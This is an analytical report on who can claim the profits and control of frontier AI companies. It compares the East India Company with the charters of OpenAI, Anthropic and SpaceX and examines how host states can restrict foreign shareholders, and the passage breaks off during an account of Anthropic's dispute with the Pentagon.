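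The English East India Company had strategic power. Investors founded it in 1600 to trade with Asia, and by the 1760s it had its own army. After its victories at Plassey in 1757 and Buxar in 1764, the Mughal emperor granted it the right in August 1765 to collect the taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. In September, Robert Clive, who ran its affairs in Bengal, told the directors to expect about 25 million rupees a year. He expected 12.2 million rupees, or £1,650,900, to remain after 6 million for civil and military costs, 4.2 million for the local ruler and 2.6 million for the emperor.

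The East India Company's stock had a face value of £3.2 million, so paying out the whole surplus that Clive had promised would have added about 52 percentage points to a dividend that was then 6%. The shareholders quickly voted to raise the dividend to 10%, and in 1767 tried to raise it again to 12.5%, but Parliament stopped them. The government claimed that the new territory belonged to the Crown, and the company agreed to pay the state £400,000 a year. Adam Smith calculated in *The Wealth of Nations* that the increase from 6% to 10% was worth £128,000 a year to the shareholders. About 24% of the promised surplus was therefore to go to the state, while 8% went to the shareholders.

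Most of the rest never became profit. The company spent heavily on wars and administration, and its employees enriched themselves. A parliamentary committee later found that people in Bengal had given the company's employees about £2.2 million in presents between 1757 and 1765, and Clive had received £234,000 after Plassey alone. A famine in 1769 and 1770 killed millions of people in Bengal while the company went on collecting taxes.

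By 1772 the East India Company could not pay its debts. In 1773 the government lent it £1.4 million and capped its dividend at 6% until it repaid the loan. Adam Smith blamed the company's employees, who he thought had used its new fortune as an excuse for more waste and fraud. The employees who exercised the company's power in India did better than its shareholders, as the control argument would predict.

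| Year | What the British state did | Yearly dividend on £100 of stock |
|---|---|---|
| 1767 | Blocked a rise to £12.50 and claimed £400,000 a year | £10 |
| 1769 | Allowed rises of up to £1 a year | Up to £12.50 |
| 1773 | Lent the company £1.4 million and limited the dividend | £6 |
| 1784 | Put the government of India under a board of ministers | £8 |
| 1793 | Renewed the charter and claimed part of any surplus | £10.50 |
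| 1833 | Ended the company's trade and fixed the dividend | £10.50 |
| 1858 | Took over the government of India | £10.50 |
| 1874 | Bought out the shareholders at £200 | None |

Some shareholders valued their votes more than their dividends because votes gave them influence over appointments in India. Smith wrote that a man might buy £1,000 of stock, enough for one vote, to gain a share "not in the plunder, yet in the appointment of the plunderers of India". He could then find posts for his friends. The India Act of 1784 reduced this influence. It created a Board of Control, made up of ministers, with power to direct the company on civil, military and tax matters, and it stopped shareholders from overturning decisions the board had approved. The directors kept control of trade and most appointments.

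Parliament protected the income of the East India Company's shareholders much more than their power. In 1833 it set the dividend at £630,000 a year on £6 million of stock, to be paid from Indian taxes. By the 1850s those taxes came to roughly £30 million a year, so shareholders received about 2% of the revenue of the territory their company ruled. The Crown took over the government of India after the rebellion of 1857 but kept paying the dividend. When it bought out the stock in 1874, it paid £12 million, twice the face value.

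An investor with £1,000 of stock received £60 a year before the company ruled Bengal and £105 a year when it ruled much of India. Dutch stockholders received the same dividends and no part of the empire. The shareholders of a modern AI company might do worse or better. The East India Company won its power in a country months away by sea, and Parliament took nearly two decades to bring it under regular supervision. An AI company's staff and most of its computers are usually within reach of the host state's police. But many British politicians owned East India stock, and Parliament could make Indian taxpayers pay for generous treatment of the shareholders.

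## What company charters leave for shareholders

Parliament fixed the East India Company's dividend in 1833, so stockholders' income no longer grew with the revenue the company collected in India. OpenAI's 2019 contracts with investors also limited their payouts, years before it had any profit to share. Limits like these determine h, the fraction of a company's profit that belongs to a given holder. A company sets most of them in its charter, the founding document that lists its classes of shares and the rights of each, and the rest in contracts with particular investors.

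### OpenAI's cap on returns

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which cannot sell shares, so in 2019 it set up a limited partnership to raise money for computing. Investors and employees became limited partners, entitled to part of the returns, while the nonprofit kept control. OpenAI explained at the time that each limited partner agreed in advance to a maximum return, and anything beyond it would go to the nonprofit. The maximum for first-round investors was 100 times what they invested.

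An investor who had not reached the maximum return still could not insist on payment. Only a minority of the nonprofit's board could hold stakes in the partnership, and only members without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with OpenAI's mission, including any decision to pay investors.

Suppose an investor put $10 million into the first round, the sum TechCrunch used to explain the rule. If the stake earns $600 million, the investor keeps all of it. Payments stop at $1 billion. If the stake would have been worth $5 billion without a cap, the investor receives $1 billion and the nonprofit $4 billion, so h is a fifth of what it would otherwise have been.

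Later investors accepted lower caps. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round and that OpenAI would set different caps for later investors. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post on LessWrong, OpenAI negotiated these one by one, and Altman said in 2021 that the cap was by then in single digits. At a sixfold cap, a $10 million investment returns at most $60 million. The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would raise the caps by 20% a year from 2025, which would turn a 100-fold cap into a 619-fold one after ten increases.

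A cap that rarely applies can still remove most of a stake's value. Suppose the $10 million stake has a 50% chance of ending up worthless, a 40% chance of being worth $500 million and a 10% chance of being worth $5 billion. Its average value is

without a cap: 0.4 × $500 million + 0.1 × $5,000 million = $700 million

with the cap: 0.4 × $500 million + 0.1 × $1,000 million = $300 million.

The cap applies in one case out of ten, but it removes 57% of the average value. A government that buys AI shares as insurance against transformative AI wants them to pay out in that case.

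By 2025, OpenAI's earliest investors could plausibly have reached the 100-fold cap on their returns. Ignoring dilution, those who invested when the company was worth $3 billion or less would have reached it by the time the company was worth $300 billion. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion when it dropped the cap that October.

### Ordinary shares and a warrant

OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring replaced the old partnership interests with stock in a company named OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all holders now own the same type of ordinary stock and gain in proportion to their holdings, with no upper limit. When the deal closed, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26%, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, put the Foundation's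 stake at about $130 billion (Taylor, 2025). These percentages fall whenever OpenAI sells new shares that the existing holders do not buy.

Whether the Foundation got a fair exchange depends on how large the profits turn out to be. Suppose that the caps on all investors and employees added up to $500 billion (an invented figure), and that the nonprofit would have received everything after that. If OpenAI eventually paid out $400 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old rules, and under the new ones it receives 26%, or $104 billion. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4.5 trillion under the old rules and now gets $1.3 trillion. The new terms are worse for it whenever the total exceeds

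500 / (1 − 0.26) = about $676 billion.

The other shareholders are on the opposite side of this exchange. In the $5 trillion case, they now receive $3.7 trillion instead of $500 billion.

Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit used to hold the bulk of the claims on OpenAI's profit and gave up most of them. He compares the deal to a mugging in which the mugger demands all your money and then settles for half. OpenAI replies that the Foundation's directors had independent financial advice and approved the terms unanimously. His criticism is strongest for anyone who expects transformative AI, because that is when the old claim would have paid most. For someone who expects AI to be an ordinary successful industry, a 26% stake that counts from the first dollar may well be better.

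The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares later, which restores a little of the old arrangement. It pays out only if OpenAI's share price is above a set level after 15 years, and the further above it is, the more shares the Foundation receives. For example, OpenAI might have 1 billion shares and the warrant might cover 100 million more at $1,000 each. If the shares trade at $2,000 after 15 years, the right is worth

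100 million × ($2,000 − $1,000) = $100 billion,

which the Foundation could take as 50 million new shares. Everyone else's percentage then falls by about 5%. If the price is $1,000 or less, the Foundation gets nothing extra. A cap would have sent the nonprofit the whole gain above the limit, whereas in this example the warrant sends it about a twentieth of the company.

The Foundation has far more say over OpenAI than its 26% stake suggests. Through special voting rights, it appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors, and it can remove them. It can also veto new model releases under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Microsoft owns slightly more of the company but has no such veto.

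### The windfall clause

A company can also share extraordinary profits without capping any one investor's return. *The Windfall Clause*, by O'Keefe, Cihon, Garfinkel and colleagues (2020), suggests that AI developers make a binding promise, well before they know who will succeed, to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, set as a percentage of world output. The portion given away would rise in steps as profits grew.

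Suppose a company promises nothing on annual profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% of profits between 1% and 10%. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so the first threshold is $120 billion and the second is $1.2 trillion. A company that earned $2.2 trillion in a year would owe

1% × $1,080 billion + 20% × $1,000 billion = $211 billion,

or 9.6% of its profit. Someone with 2% of the company would be entitled to about $39.8 billion that year instead of $44 billion.

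A cap depends on what each investor paid, so two people with identical stakes can face very different limits. The windfall clause depends only on the company's total profit and takes the same percentage from every shareholder, whenever they bought. Shareholders keep most of every extra dollar under the clause, whereas a shareholder who has reached a cap gains nothing from further growth. The clause is therefore much better for late buyers such as governments. If Anthropic made the $120 billion a year in profit that its listing value requires, this version of the clause would cost them nothing.

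Some of the donated money might also reach countries that own no shares, if the company promised to spend it abroad. That promise would be hard to enforce once it became expensive. A company that owed $211 billion a year would have a strong motive to move profits into another firm or spend them before they counted as profits. The clause also applies only to profit, so it brings in nothing from military or political power that nobody pays for.

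### Microsoft's rights and the declaration of AGI

Microsoft's contractual rights to OpenAI's technology once depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Fortune reported that the 2019 agreement made Microsoft the preferred partner for commercialising any OpenAI technology short of AGI. Microsoft's licence would not cover AGI, and OpenAI's own board was to decide when the company had built it, even though OpenAI stood to gain from ending Microsoft's rights.

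The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had also agreed on a financial test, which OpenAI would meet once it had systems able to earn its earliest investors about $100 billion. This is much easier to measure than intelligence, but it ties the end of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's commercial success.

The October 2025 agreement changed who decides whether OpenAI has reached AGI and what happens if it has. An independent panel of experts must now verify any such claim by OpenAI. Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, and Fortune (2025) reported that this includes AGI models. But Particle.news' *OpenAI Finalizes Shift to Public-Benefit Company as Microsoft Takes 27% Stake*, a digest of other outlets' reporting, cites Bloomberg for the claim that Microsoft might go on receiving about 20% of OpenAI's revenue only until the panel confirmed AGI. On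 annual revenue of $50 billion, that would be $10 billion a year. For a 27% stake to bring Microsoft the same amount in dividends, OpenAI would have to distribute about $37 billion in profit. Since OpenAI pays a share of revenue before deducting its costs, such a contract can pay far more than the stock for years.

In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their terms again. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would run through 2030, up to a total limit, regardless of what OpenAI's technology had achieved, and Microsoft's licence through 2032 would no longer be exclusive. The declaration of AGI has therefore lost most of its financial importance.

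A government that bargained for access as Davidson proposes would also have to settle which systems the contract covered and who decided. Access to "current models" might exclude the first strategically important system, and the contract would offer little protection if the developer or its host state decided which systems counted as strategically important. Microsoft secured its access to AGI models when OpenAI needed its agreement to restructure. A middle power that simply buys stock on an exchange has no comparable chance to bargain.

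### How new shares shrink a stake

Dilution can shrink a holder's percentage without any special clause, because growing companies keep issuing shares. If the new shares make up 10% of the enlarged company in each round, existing holders keep 90% of their percentage each time. After five rounds, a 2% stake has become

2% × 0.9⁵ = 1.18%.

Dilution costs the holder nothing if the company sells the new shares for what they are worth. Suppose the company is worth $1,000 billion before a round, so a 2% stake is worth $20 billion. New investors pay $111 billion for 10% of the enlarged company. The company is then worth $1,111 billion, including the cash, and the holder's stake, now 1.8%, is still worth $20 billion.

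If the company gives the new shares away, no cash comes in. The company is still worth $1,000 billion and the old holder's 1.8% is worth $18 billion. Five such rounds would reduce the stake to $11.8 billion, a loss of 41%. In general, the fraction of value that old holders lose in one round is

loss = f × (1 − q),

where f is the new shares as a fraction of the enlarged company and q is the issue price as a fraction of what a share was worth before. Shares at half price that make up 10% of the company cost the old holders 5%. When a state takes shares without paying, as it would under some of the American proposals for public stakes, q is zero and the loss equals f.

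Companies also issue shares cheaply to employees. These shares partly replace cash pay, so shareholders lose less than the formula implies. They transfer wealth from shareholders to insiders when insiders award themselves more than they would earn elsewhere.

At the offer price of $83 a share in its listing, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, and about $1.5 trillion including shares it had promised, such as employees' options, according to The Tech Portal. A fund that owned 1% of the existing shares therefore owned about 0.73% once the promised shares were counted. The lower percentage is the better basis for estimating what a stake will earn.

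The listing diluted the earlier holders a little. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that about 956 million of the 980 million shares in the initial sale were new. They made up roughly 5% of the fully diluted company. The first trade was at $111.50, so if that was a fair price, Anthropic sold the new shares about a quarter too cheaply. By the formula, this cost the earlier holders about 1.4% of their value. First-day prices are often too high, so the loss may have been smaller.

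Convertible notes are loans that the lender can exchange for shares, often at a price agreed in advance. They cost existing shareholders more when the company does well. Suppose a lender puts in $10 billion with the right to convert at $40 a share. If the price reaches $80, the lender receives 250 million shares worth $20 billion, and the other shareholders bear the $10 billion difference. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion came from the rising value of such notes and similar instruments, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Mowshowitz treats this as an accounting effect of the company's rising value, which is right in that the $72.4 billion did not use up cash. But for existing shareholders, it roughly measures what Anthropic gave up by raising that money before its share price rose.

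Stock exchange rules give outside shareholders limited protection. Nasdaq generally requires a shareholder vote before a listed company privately sells new shares equal to 20% or more of its existing stock at a price below market. But insiders who control the vote can approve the sale themselves.

### Who holds the votes at Anthropic

Anyone with £1,000 of East India Company stock had a vote that could help elect a director. But Anthropic warns buyers of its Class A shares in its prospectus that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The founders' Class F share keeps 50.1% of the general vote however many other shares the company issues, so dilution reduces the founders' claim on profit but not their control.

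The founders' share of the company could fall far below their share of the votes. Each of the seven owns about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Together they would then own about 336 million shares, or about 1.9% of the fully diluted company, and still have 50.1% of the votes. According to Lichtenberg, a founder could give away 98% of their equity and still have a say over the controlling share of the votes.

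Other people would then receive nearly all the money from the founders' decisions. This could be good for outside shareholders who want the company to consider more than profit, since the founders would lose little by turning down a lucrative weapons contract. But the founders would also lose little by making a decision that ruined the shareholders.

However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than the founders, elects four of the seven directors, through a special Class T share. By late October 2026, the trust had filled four of its own five seats. Its trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees side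 with them. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which give them votes on a few matters but no money.

Outside holders could still matter in two situations. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, it follows the split among Class A holders, so their majority decides. The founders can also lose control if the company that holds the share has fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row. A 450-day transition then begins, after which the Class F and Class E shares disappear without payment. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* gives these terms. Once those shares are gone, Class A holders would control general votes, but the trust would still elect most of the board, because its share has no expiry date.

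These terms were not fixed when the early investors bought. According to The Legal 500, the first draft of Anthropic's prospectus had no founder share, and the company added one in a later amendment. OpenAI, by contrast, lifted a limit on investors. Both companies had paid investors little or no profit when they changed terms that had looked settled, and small outside investors had no practical way to stop them.

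Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both public benefit corporations. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company have to serve the shareholders' financial interest, but directors of a public benefit corporation must balance that interest against the interests of people the company affects and a purpose written into the charter. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity, so its directors can turn down profitable sales with less legal risk than most. Delaware law lets shareholders sue if directors ignore the duty to balance, but only if those shareholders own at least 2% of the stock or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Directors who are informed and have no personal interest in the decision will usually win. A foreign pension fund could easily afford to sue but would have a hard time proving that a rational board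 had chosen the wrong balance.

Shareholders without effective votes do not necessarily earn less. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have gone public in the United States since 1980. Over their first three years, those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The share structure may not have caused the better returns, since the founders of very promising companies can probably demand control more easily. Even so, a fund that only wants money has little reason to avoid companies with more than one class of shares. The figures are less reassuring for a government that hopes, as Bostrom does, that shareholders could steer a company away from a dangerous product.

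### SpaceX and the one-man vote

SpaceX, which owns xAI, has a simpler arrangement. Class A shares carry one vote and Class B shares carry ten, and Class B holders elect a majority of the board, as Fortune (2026) reported. Elon Musk held 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of Class B in the May 2026 filing, which gave him 85.1% of all votes, according to investingLive (2026).

Those percentages imply that the Class B shares carry about 90% of the votes. An investor who had bought every Class A share that Musk did not own would have had about 47% of the equity and 9% of the votes, and could not have removed him. Only Class B holders can dismiss Musk as chief executive or chairman, so he can be removed only if he votes for it, as a group of fund overseers complained in a letter. Fortune (2026) reports that the overseers thought the two share classes violated the principle of one share, one vote. They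 also correctly predicted that SpaceX would claim "controlled company" status, which exempts it from some of Nasdaq's governance rules.

Investors could get a claim on SpaceX's profit much more easily than control of the company. SpaceX's *EU Prospectus Summary* (2026) offered ordinary investors in the European Union up to 55,555,555 Class A shares, worth about $7.5 billion at the offer price of $135.

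OpenAI has not published a prospectus. It announced in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) that it had sent a draft to American regulators, but had not chosen a date for listing and might wait because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. Until it lists, outsiders can buy shares only through private deals and cannot read the full terms that a listed company must publish.

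| | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceX (owner of xAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed? | No | Nasdaq, November 2026 | Nasdaq, June 2026 |
| Who chooses most of the board | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Class B holders, mainly Musk |
| Claim on profit of whoever does | About 26% when the 2025 deal closed | None | About half |
| General votes open to outside holders | No public shares | Less than 49.9% | About 9% |

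### Dividends, debts and warnings

Anthropic's shareholders probably won't receive dividends for a long time. When the company amended its filing in November 2026, it had committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is roughly 13 years of sales at the pace of its third-quarter revenue, $17 billion. About $70 billion was due within a year, and the company had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Suppliers must be paid before shareholders. The Tech Portal reports that the company also went from an operating profit in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. This is not unusual for a company that expects to grow several-fold, but it means that a shareholder who needs money soon has to sell shares rather than rely on dividends.

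Most investors who held Anthropic shares before its listing agreed not to sell them for up to 180 days, and those with more than 0.5% of the company agreed to wait up to 365 days. At the listing value, 0.5% is worth $7.5 billion, so the longer period could apply to a sovereign fund that had bought heavily before the listing. The largest holders may therefore be unable to sell if the host state changes its policy in the first year.

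Shareholders can also receive cash through a takeover, but Anthropic warns that its structure makes one less likely. According to the prospectus, as quoted by Financial Express, the governance terms could deprive holders of a chance to sell above the market price. Part of a rare AI developer's value might be what a rival or a government would pay to control it, but outside shareholders can collect that only if the founders and the trust allow a sale.

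Anthropic might also choose to earn less. On the day of the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told investors that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and that it would not bend to business pressure. Mowshowitz, reading the prospectus a few weeks earlier, thought the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Amodei's statement and the prospectus, as Mowshowitz read it, cannot both be a full guide to what the company will do. A fund that wants the highest return should probably take Amodei at his word and pay a little less for the shares.

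Anthropic warns that damages from a "catastrophic AI-related incident" could be so large that it could not buy insurance against them. Victims' claims would come before those of shareholders, so a company worth $1.5 trillion that owed $2 trillion in damages would leave its shareholders with nothing. Limited liability means that shareholders could lose no more than they had invested, but a government shareholder could also have to pay for the damage in its own country.

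## Whether the host state would let foreign owners keep and use their claims

Even if an AI company's charter gives a foreign fund a full share of the profit, the host state can stop the fund from collecting it. The US government could block the dividends, forbid a sale or make the votes useless without taking the shares. These measures would matter most once the company had become vital to American security, when the stake might also be worth most. Bostrom argues that foreigners would be safer as owners of an American company than as partners in a treaty, because the Constitution protects property. His argument is strong against outright confiscation but weaker against the many measures that restrict owners while letting them keep their shares.

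### The Constitution or a treaty

Bostrom first considers the United States' record of keeping promises to other nations. After the Second World War, it ended atomic cooperation with Britain despite a written agreement to continue. The 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie, which the Senate ratified, guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux, but the army seized them in 1876 and 1877 after the discovery of gold there. A treaty partner has few remedies in American courts. If Congress passes a law that contradicts a treaty, judges apply whichever came later. Some treaties also have no force in court until Congress passes a law to carry them out, which it may never do.

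Congress cannot override the Constitution in this way. Under the Fifth Amendment, the government has to follow due process and pay "just compensation" when it takes property, and foreign owners can sue for it. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 1931, when a Russian company claimed payment for ships that the United States had requisitioned during the First World War. The United States did not recognise the Russian government at the time, but the Court held that the company was entitled to compensation, as a citizen of a friendly country would be. The Court has also stopped a wartime seizure. President Truman took over the steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and had to return them within two months.

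Bostrom lists several exceptions. In 1933 Congress cancelled contract clauses that let lenders demand repayment in gold, and a government bondholder lost his case in the Supreme Court, five to four. Most justices thought Congress had no right to break the government's own promise, but the five in the majority found that he had suffered no loss he could claim. Japanese Americans lost homes and businesses during their internment in the Second World War, and Congress paid survivors $20,000 each only after 1988. The government has also frozen or seized foreigners' assets during security crises. With enough political support, the country could even amend the Constitution.

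The Black Hills also show a limit to the constitutional protection. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled under the Fifth Amendment that the government had taken the land illegally, and awarded the Sioux $100 million. They have refused the money because they want the land. An owner who wins such a case gets a payment, possibly a century late, and does not get the property back. That might satisfy a pension fund, but it would not help a government that had bought shares to influence what the company built.

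The payment is also normally the market price, which may have collapsed by then. Schneier and Sanders's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes a takeover if the companies fail on the stock market, with no golden parachute for investors. Compensation would then be small because the shares would be worth little. A government could also reduce the price first. If an export ban cut a company's value from $1,500 billion to $600 billion and the government nationalised it two years later, shareholders would probably get only 40% of the original value. Courts try to ignore a fall in value that the seizure itself caused, but a fall caused by an earlier, separate regulation would probably reduce compensation.

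Some middle powers have a treaty remedy for investors. Under the trade agreement between South Korea and the United States, a Korean investor can take the American government to international arbitration. But either government can set aside its obligations for measures it considers necessary for its security, and the arbitrators have to accept this. Canadian investors lost most of their right to arbitration when a new North American trade agreement replaced the old one in 2020. So Bostrom is probably right that, for most middle powers, American courts offer more than any existing treaty.

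### Powers that stop short of taking

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American companies. The president can block or undo these purchases. The committee can also review a small foreign stake in a company with critical technology if the stake brings a board seat, a say in decisions or access to secret technical information. A foreign fund that buys 1% of Anthropic on the stock exchange gets none of these, so it is unlikely to face a review. A government that bargained for access or influence along with its investment, as Davidson recommends, would be much more likely to face one.

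Courts give foreign owners limited help against forced sales. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese executives, to sell wind farm projects it had bought near a naval site in Oregon. An appeals court ruled two years later that the government had to show Ralls its unclassified evidence and let it respond. But the court did not question the president's judgement about security, and the case ended in a settlement. Congress can also order a sale. In 2024 it required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see the app shut down, and the Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously. ByteDance kept just under 20% of the new company that took over the business in January 2026.

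Companies that do secret work for the government face tighter rules. Bostrom notes that the government may cap foreign ownership or restrict foreign investors' votes and access to information. Under the strictest arrangements, American citizens with security clearance vote the foreign owner's shares on almost everything, but the owner still receives the profit. BAE Systems, a British company, has a large American subsidiary that makes weapons for the Pentagon under a milder agreement of this type. BAE collects the subsidiary's profits but cannot see much of its work.

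The Defense Production Act, which puts the government's orders first, affects customers more than shareholders. A company can normally refuse such an order if the buyer won't pay its usual prices. Suppose an AI company has enough computing power for $100 billion of sales a year, and the Pentagon claims a third of it at the usual price. The company's revenue doesn't change, so a Japanese shareholder's dividend is safe, but a Japanese carmaker that had built its factories around the model could lose access to it.

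Emergency sanctions are the greatest danger to the money. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can declare an emergency and freeze property that belongs to a foreign state or its citizens. The owner keeps the title but cannot sell, and any dividends go into a blocked account. Courts have generally held that a freeze is not a taking, so the government owes no compensation. Even if the owner eventually gets everything back, the delay is expensive. If the blocked account earns 4% a year and the owner needs 8%, a dollar frozen for ten years is worth

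1.04¹⁰ / 1.08¹⁰ = 69 cents.

In a war the government can go further and take the property permanently. During the First World War the US government seized the American business of the German company Bayer, including its aspirin trademark, and sold it to an American firm.

An allied fund may think such a freeze very unlikely, but it gets no discount for accepting the risk. American investors don't face it, and they largely set the price. Take the share that pays $4 a year and costs $50 at a required return of 8%. If a foreign holder has a 2% chance each year of losing everything for political reasons, the share is worth only

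4 × 0.98 / (0.08 + 0.02) = $39.20

to that holder, who still has to pay $50. At a 10% chance it is worth $20.

Taxes raise few constitutional problems. Anthropic already lists special taxes on AI among its risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). A tax can take money from foreigners without singling them out. Suppose a company makes a profit of $100 billion, foreigners own 40% of it, and Congress taxes the profit at 50%. Foreign shareholders lose $20 billion and American shareholders lose $30 billion, but the US Treasury collects $50 billion, so the country gains $20 billion at the foreigners' expense.

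Congress has also come close to imposing a tax on foreigners alone. Foreign governments normally pay no American tax on dividends from small stakes. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have ended this exemption for countries whose taxes the House considered unfair, probably including the UK, Canada and much of Europe. The tax on dividends paid to investors from those countries could have risen to 50%. Congress dropped the clause a month later, after investors objected and the Treasury reached an agreement with other rich countries.

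### Nexperia and its Chinese owner

Wingtech, a Chinese company, owned Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. In September 2025 the Dutch government barred Nexperia from making significant changes to its assets, technology, operations or staff for a year. The government feared that Nexperia would move its technology and production to China, according to IO+'s *Chinese court freezes €270 million in Nexperia holdings* (2026). A Dutch court then suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and put Wingtech's shares under independent management.

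China responded by restricting exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which left carmakers short of parts. The Dutch government suspended its order in November 2025. But in February 2026 the court kept its separate measures in place while it investigated how Nexperia had been run. Wingtech still legally owned Nexperia, but court-appointed managers controlled the shares.

Wingtech's revenue then fell by more than 90% in the first half of 2026, and its auditor could not verify 57% of its assets, most of them in Nexperia companies that Wingtech couldn't access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026). Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reports that Wingtech's share price had fallen more than 70% for the year by mid-November.

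Wingtech has fought back in China by suing Nexperia for 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion. In August a court in Dongguan froze Nexperia's stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries, worth 2.14 billion yuan, until August 2029. Even if Wingtech won and could take all of the frozen stakes, they would cover only about 27% of its claim.

The dispute was still growing in November 2026. The Dutch court added restrictions on Wingtech, with penalties of up to €300 million, and Wingtech said it would appeal. Nexperia announced a $2 billion claim against Wingtech. The court's managers have proposed that Wingtech keep the Chinese operations and hold only a minority stake in the rest, according to *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Wingtech rejected the proposal as expropriation. The Dutch court has not taken Wingtech's shares,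 but Wingtech can neither run Nexperia nor see its accounts, and may soon have to accept a minority stake, so it has lost much of what the shares were worth.

### US Steel and its Japanese owner

Japan is an American ally, but its largest steelmaker, Nippon Steel, had more trouble getting US approval to buy US Steel than paying for it. The companies agreed to the deal in December 2023. President Biden blocked it on security grounds in January 2025, after a CFIUS review ended without agreement. President Trump allowed it that June, and Nippon Steel paid $14.9 billion for the whole company.

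Trump let Nippon Steel buy US Steel on the condition that the American government receive a golden share. Nippon Steel owns all the ordinary shares, and the government owns one special share that pays nothing. Without the president's consent, US Steel cannot move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, shift production or jobs abroad, close some plants before certain dates, or cut the roughly $11 billion of investment that Nippon Steel promised by 2028. The president also appoints one director, and most of the board must be American.

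The government used its influence within three months. US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but dropped the plan after the commerce secretary objected. A veto like this costs the owner money. If an unwanted plant lost $100 million a year for two years, the total would be $200 million, or 1.3% of what Nippon Steel paid for US Steel. But Nippon Steel still receives all the profit and makes most of the decisions about running the company.

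A golden share in an AI company could cost shareholders much more than the one at US Steel, where the vetoes concern factories and jobs. In an AI company they might cover which countries could buy the best model, and a president might use them to cut off foreign customers who provided a large part of the profit. The government would need only one share, so it could control sales without spending anything on the company.

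### Foreign holders of Russian shares

Russia went much further after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Within days, its central bank stopped brokers from selling shares for foreigners. Dividends for investors from countries the government called "unfriendly", including the United States, Japan and EU members, later went into special rouble accounts. The owners could use this money in Russia for a few purposes, such as paying taxes or buying government bonds, but needed permission to take it out. Some large companies also gained the right to ignore these shareholders' votes.

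Most of these foreign investors still legally own their Russian shares. In March 2022, MSCI removed Russian shares from its widely used share indexes at a price of effectively zero. Norway's state fund could not sell its Russian shares, which had been worth about 27 billion kroner, roughly $3 billion, at the end of 2021. Western countries added to the difficulty. London suspended trading in certificates that represented Russian shares, and sanctions stopped many payments. Payment sanctions also hurt some owners from countries on good terms with Russia, including Indian oil companies that had hundreds of millions of dollars in dividends stuck in Russian banks.

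Foreign companies could sell their Russian subsidiaries, but only on the government's terms. By late 2024 the price had to be at least 60% below market value, and the state collected a levy of 35% of market value. A seller who paid the levy could be left with only 5% of market value. Russia also put the local businesses of some companies, including the brewer Carlsberg, under temporary state management.

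Few people expect the United States to treat Japanese investors like this. The Russian case is more relevant to Bostrom's hope that rivals such as China would invest in American AI. A government that expected a war over Taiwan would know that its shares could become worthless to it in the first week of fighting, when it would most want something in return for staying out of the race.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

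The Anthropic dispute shows what a host state may do even without a foreign owner to suspect, since the company and its largest outside shareholders are American. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a deadline and reportedly threatened to use the Defense Production Act. After talks failed, he announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. He made the formal decision four days later, on 3 March, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

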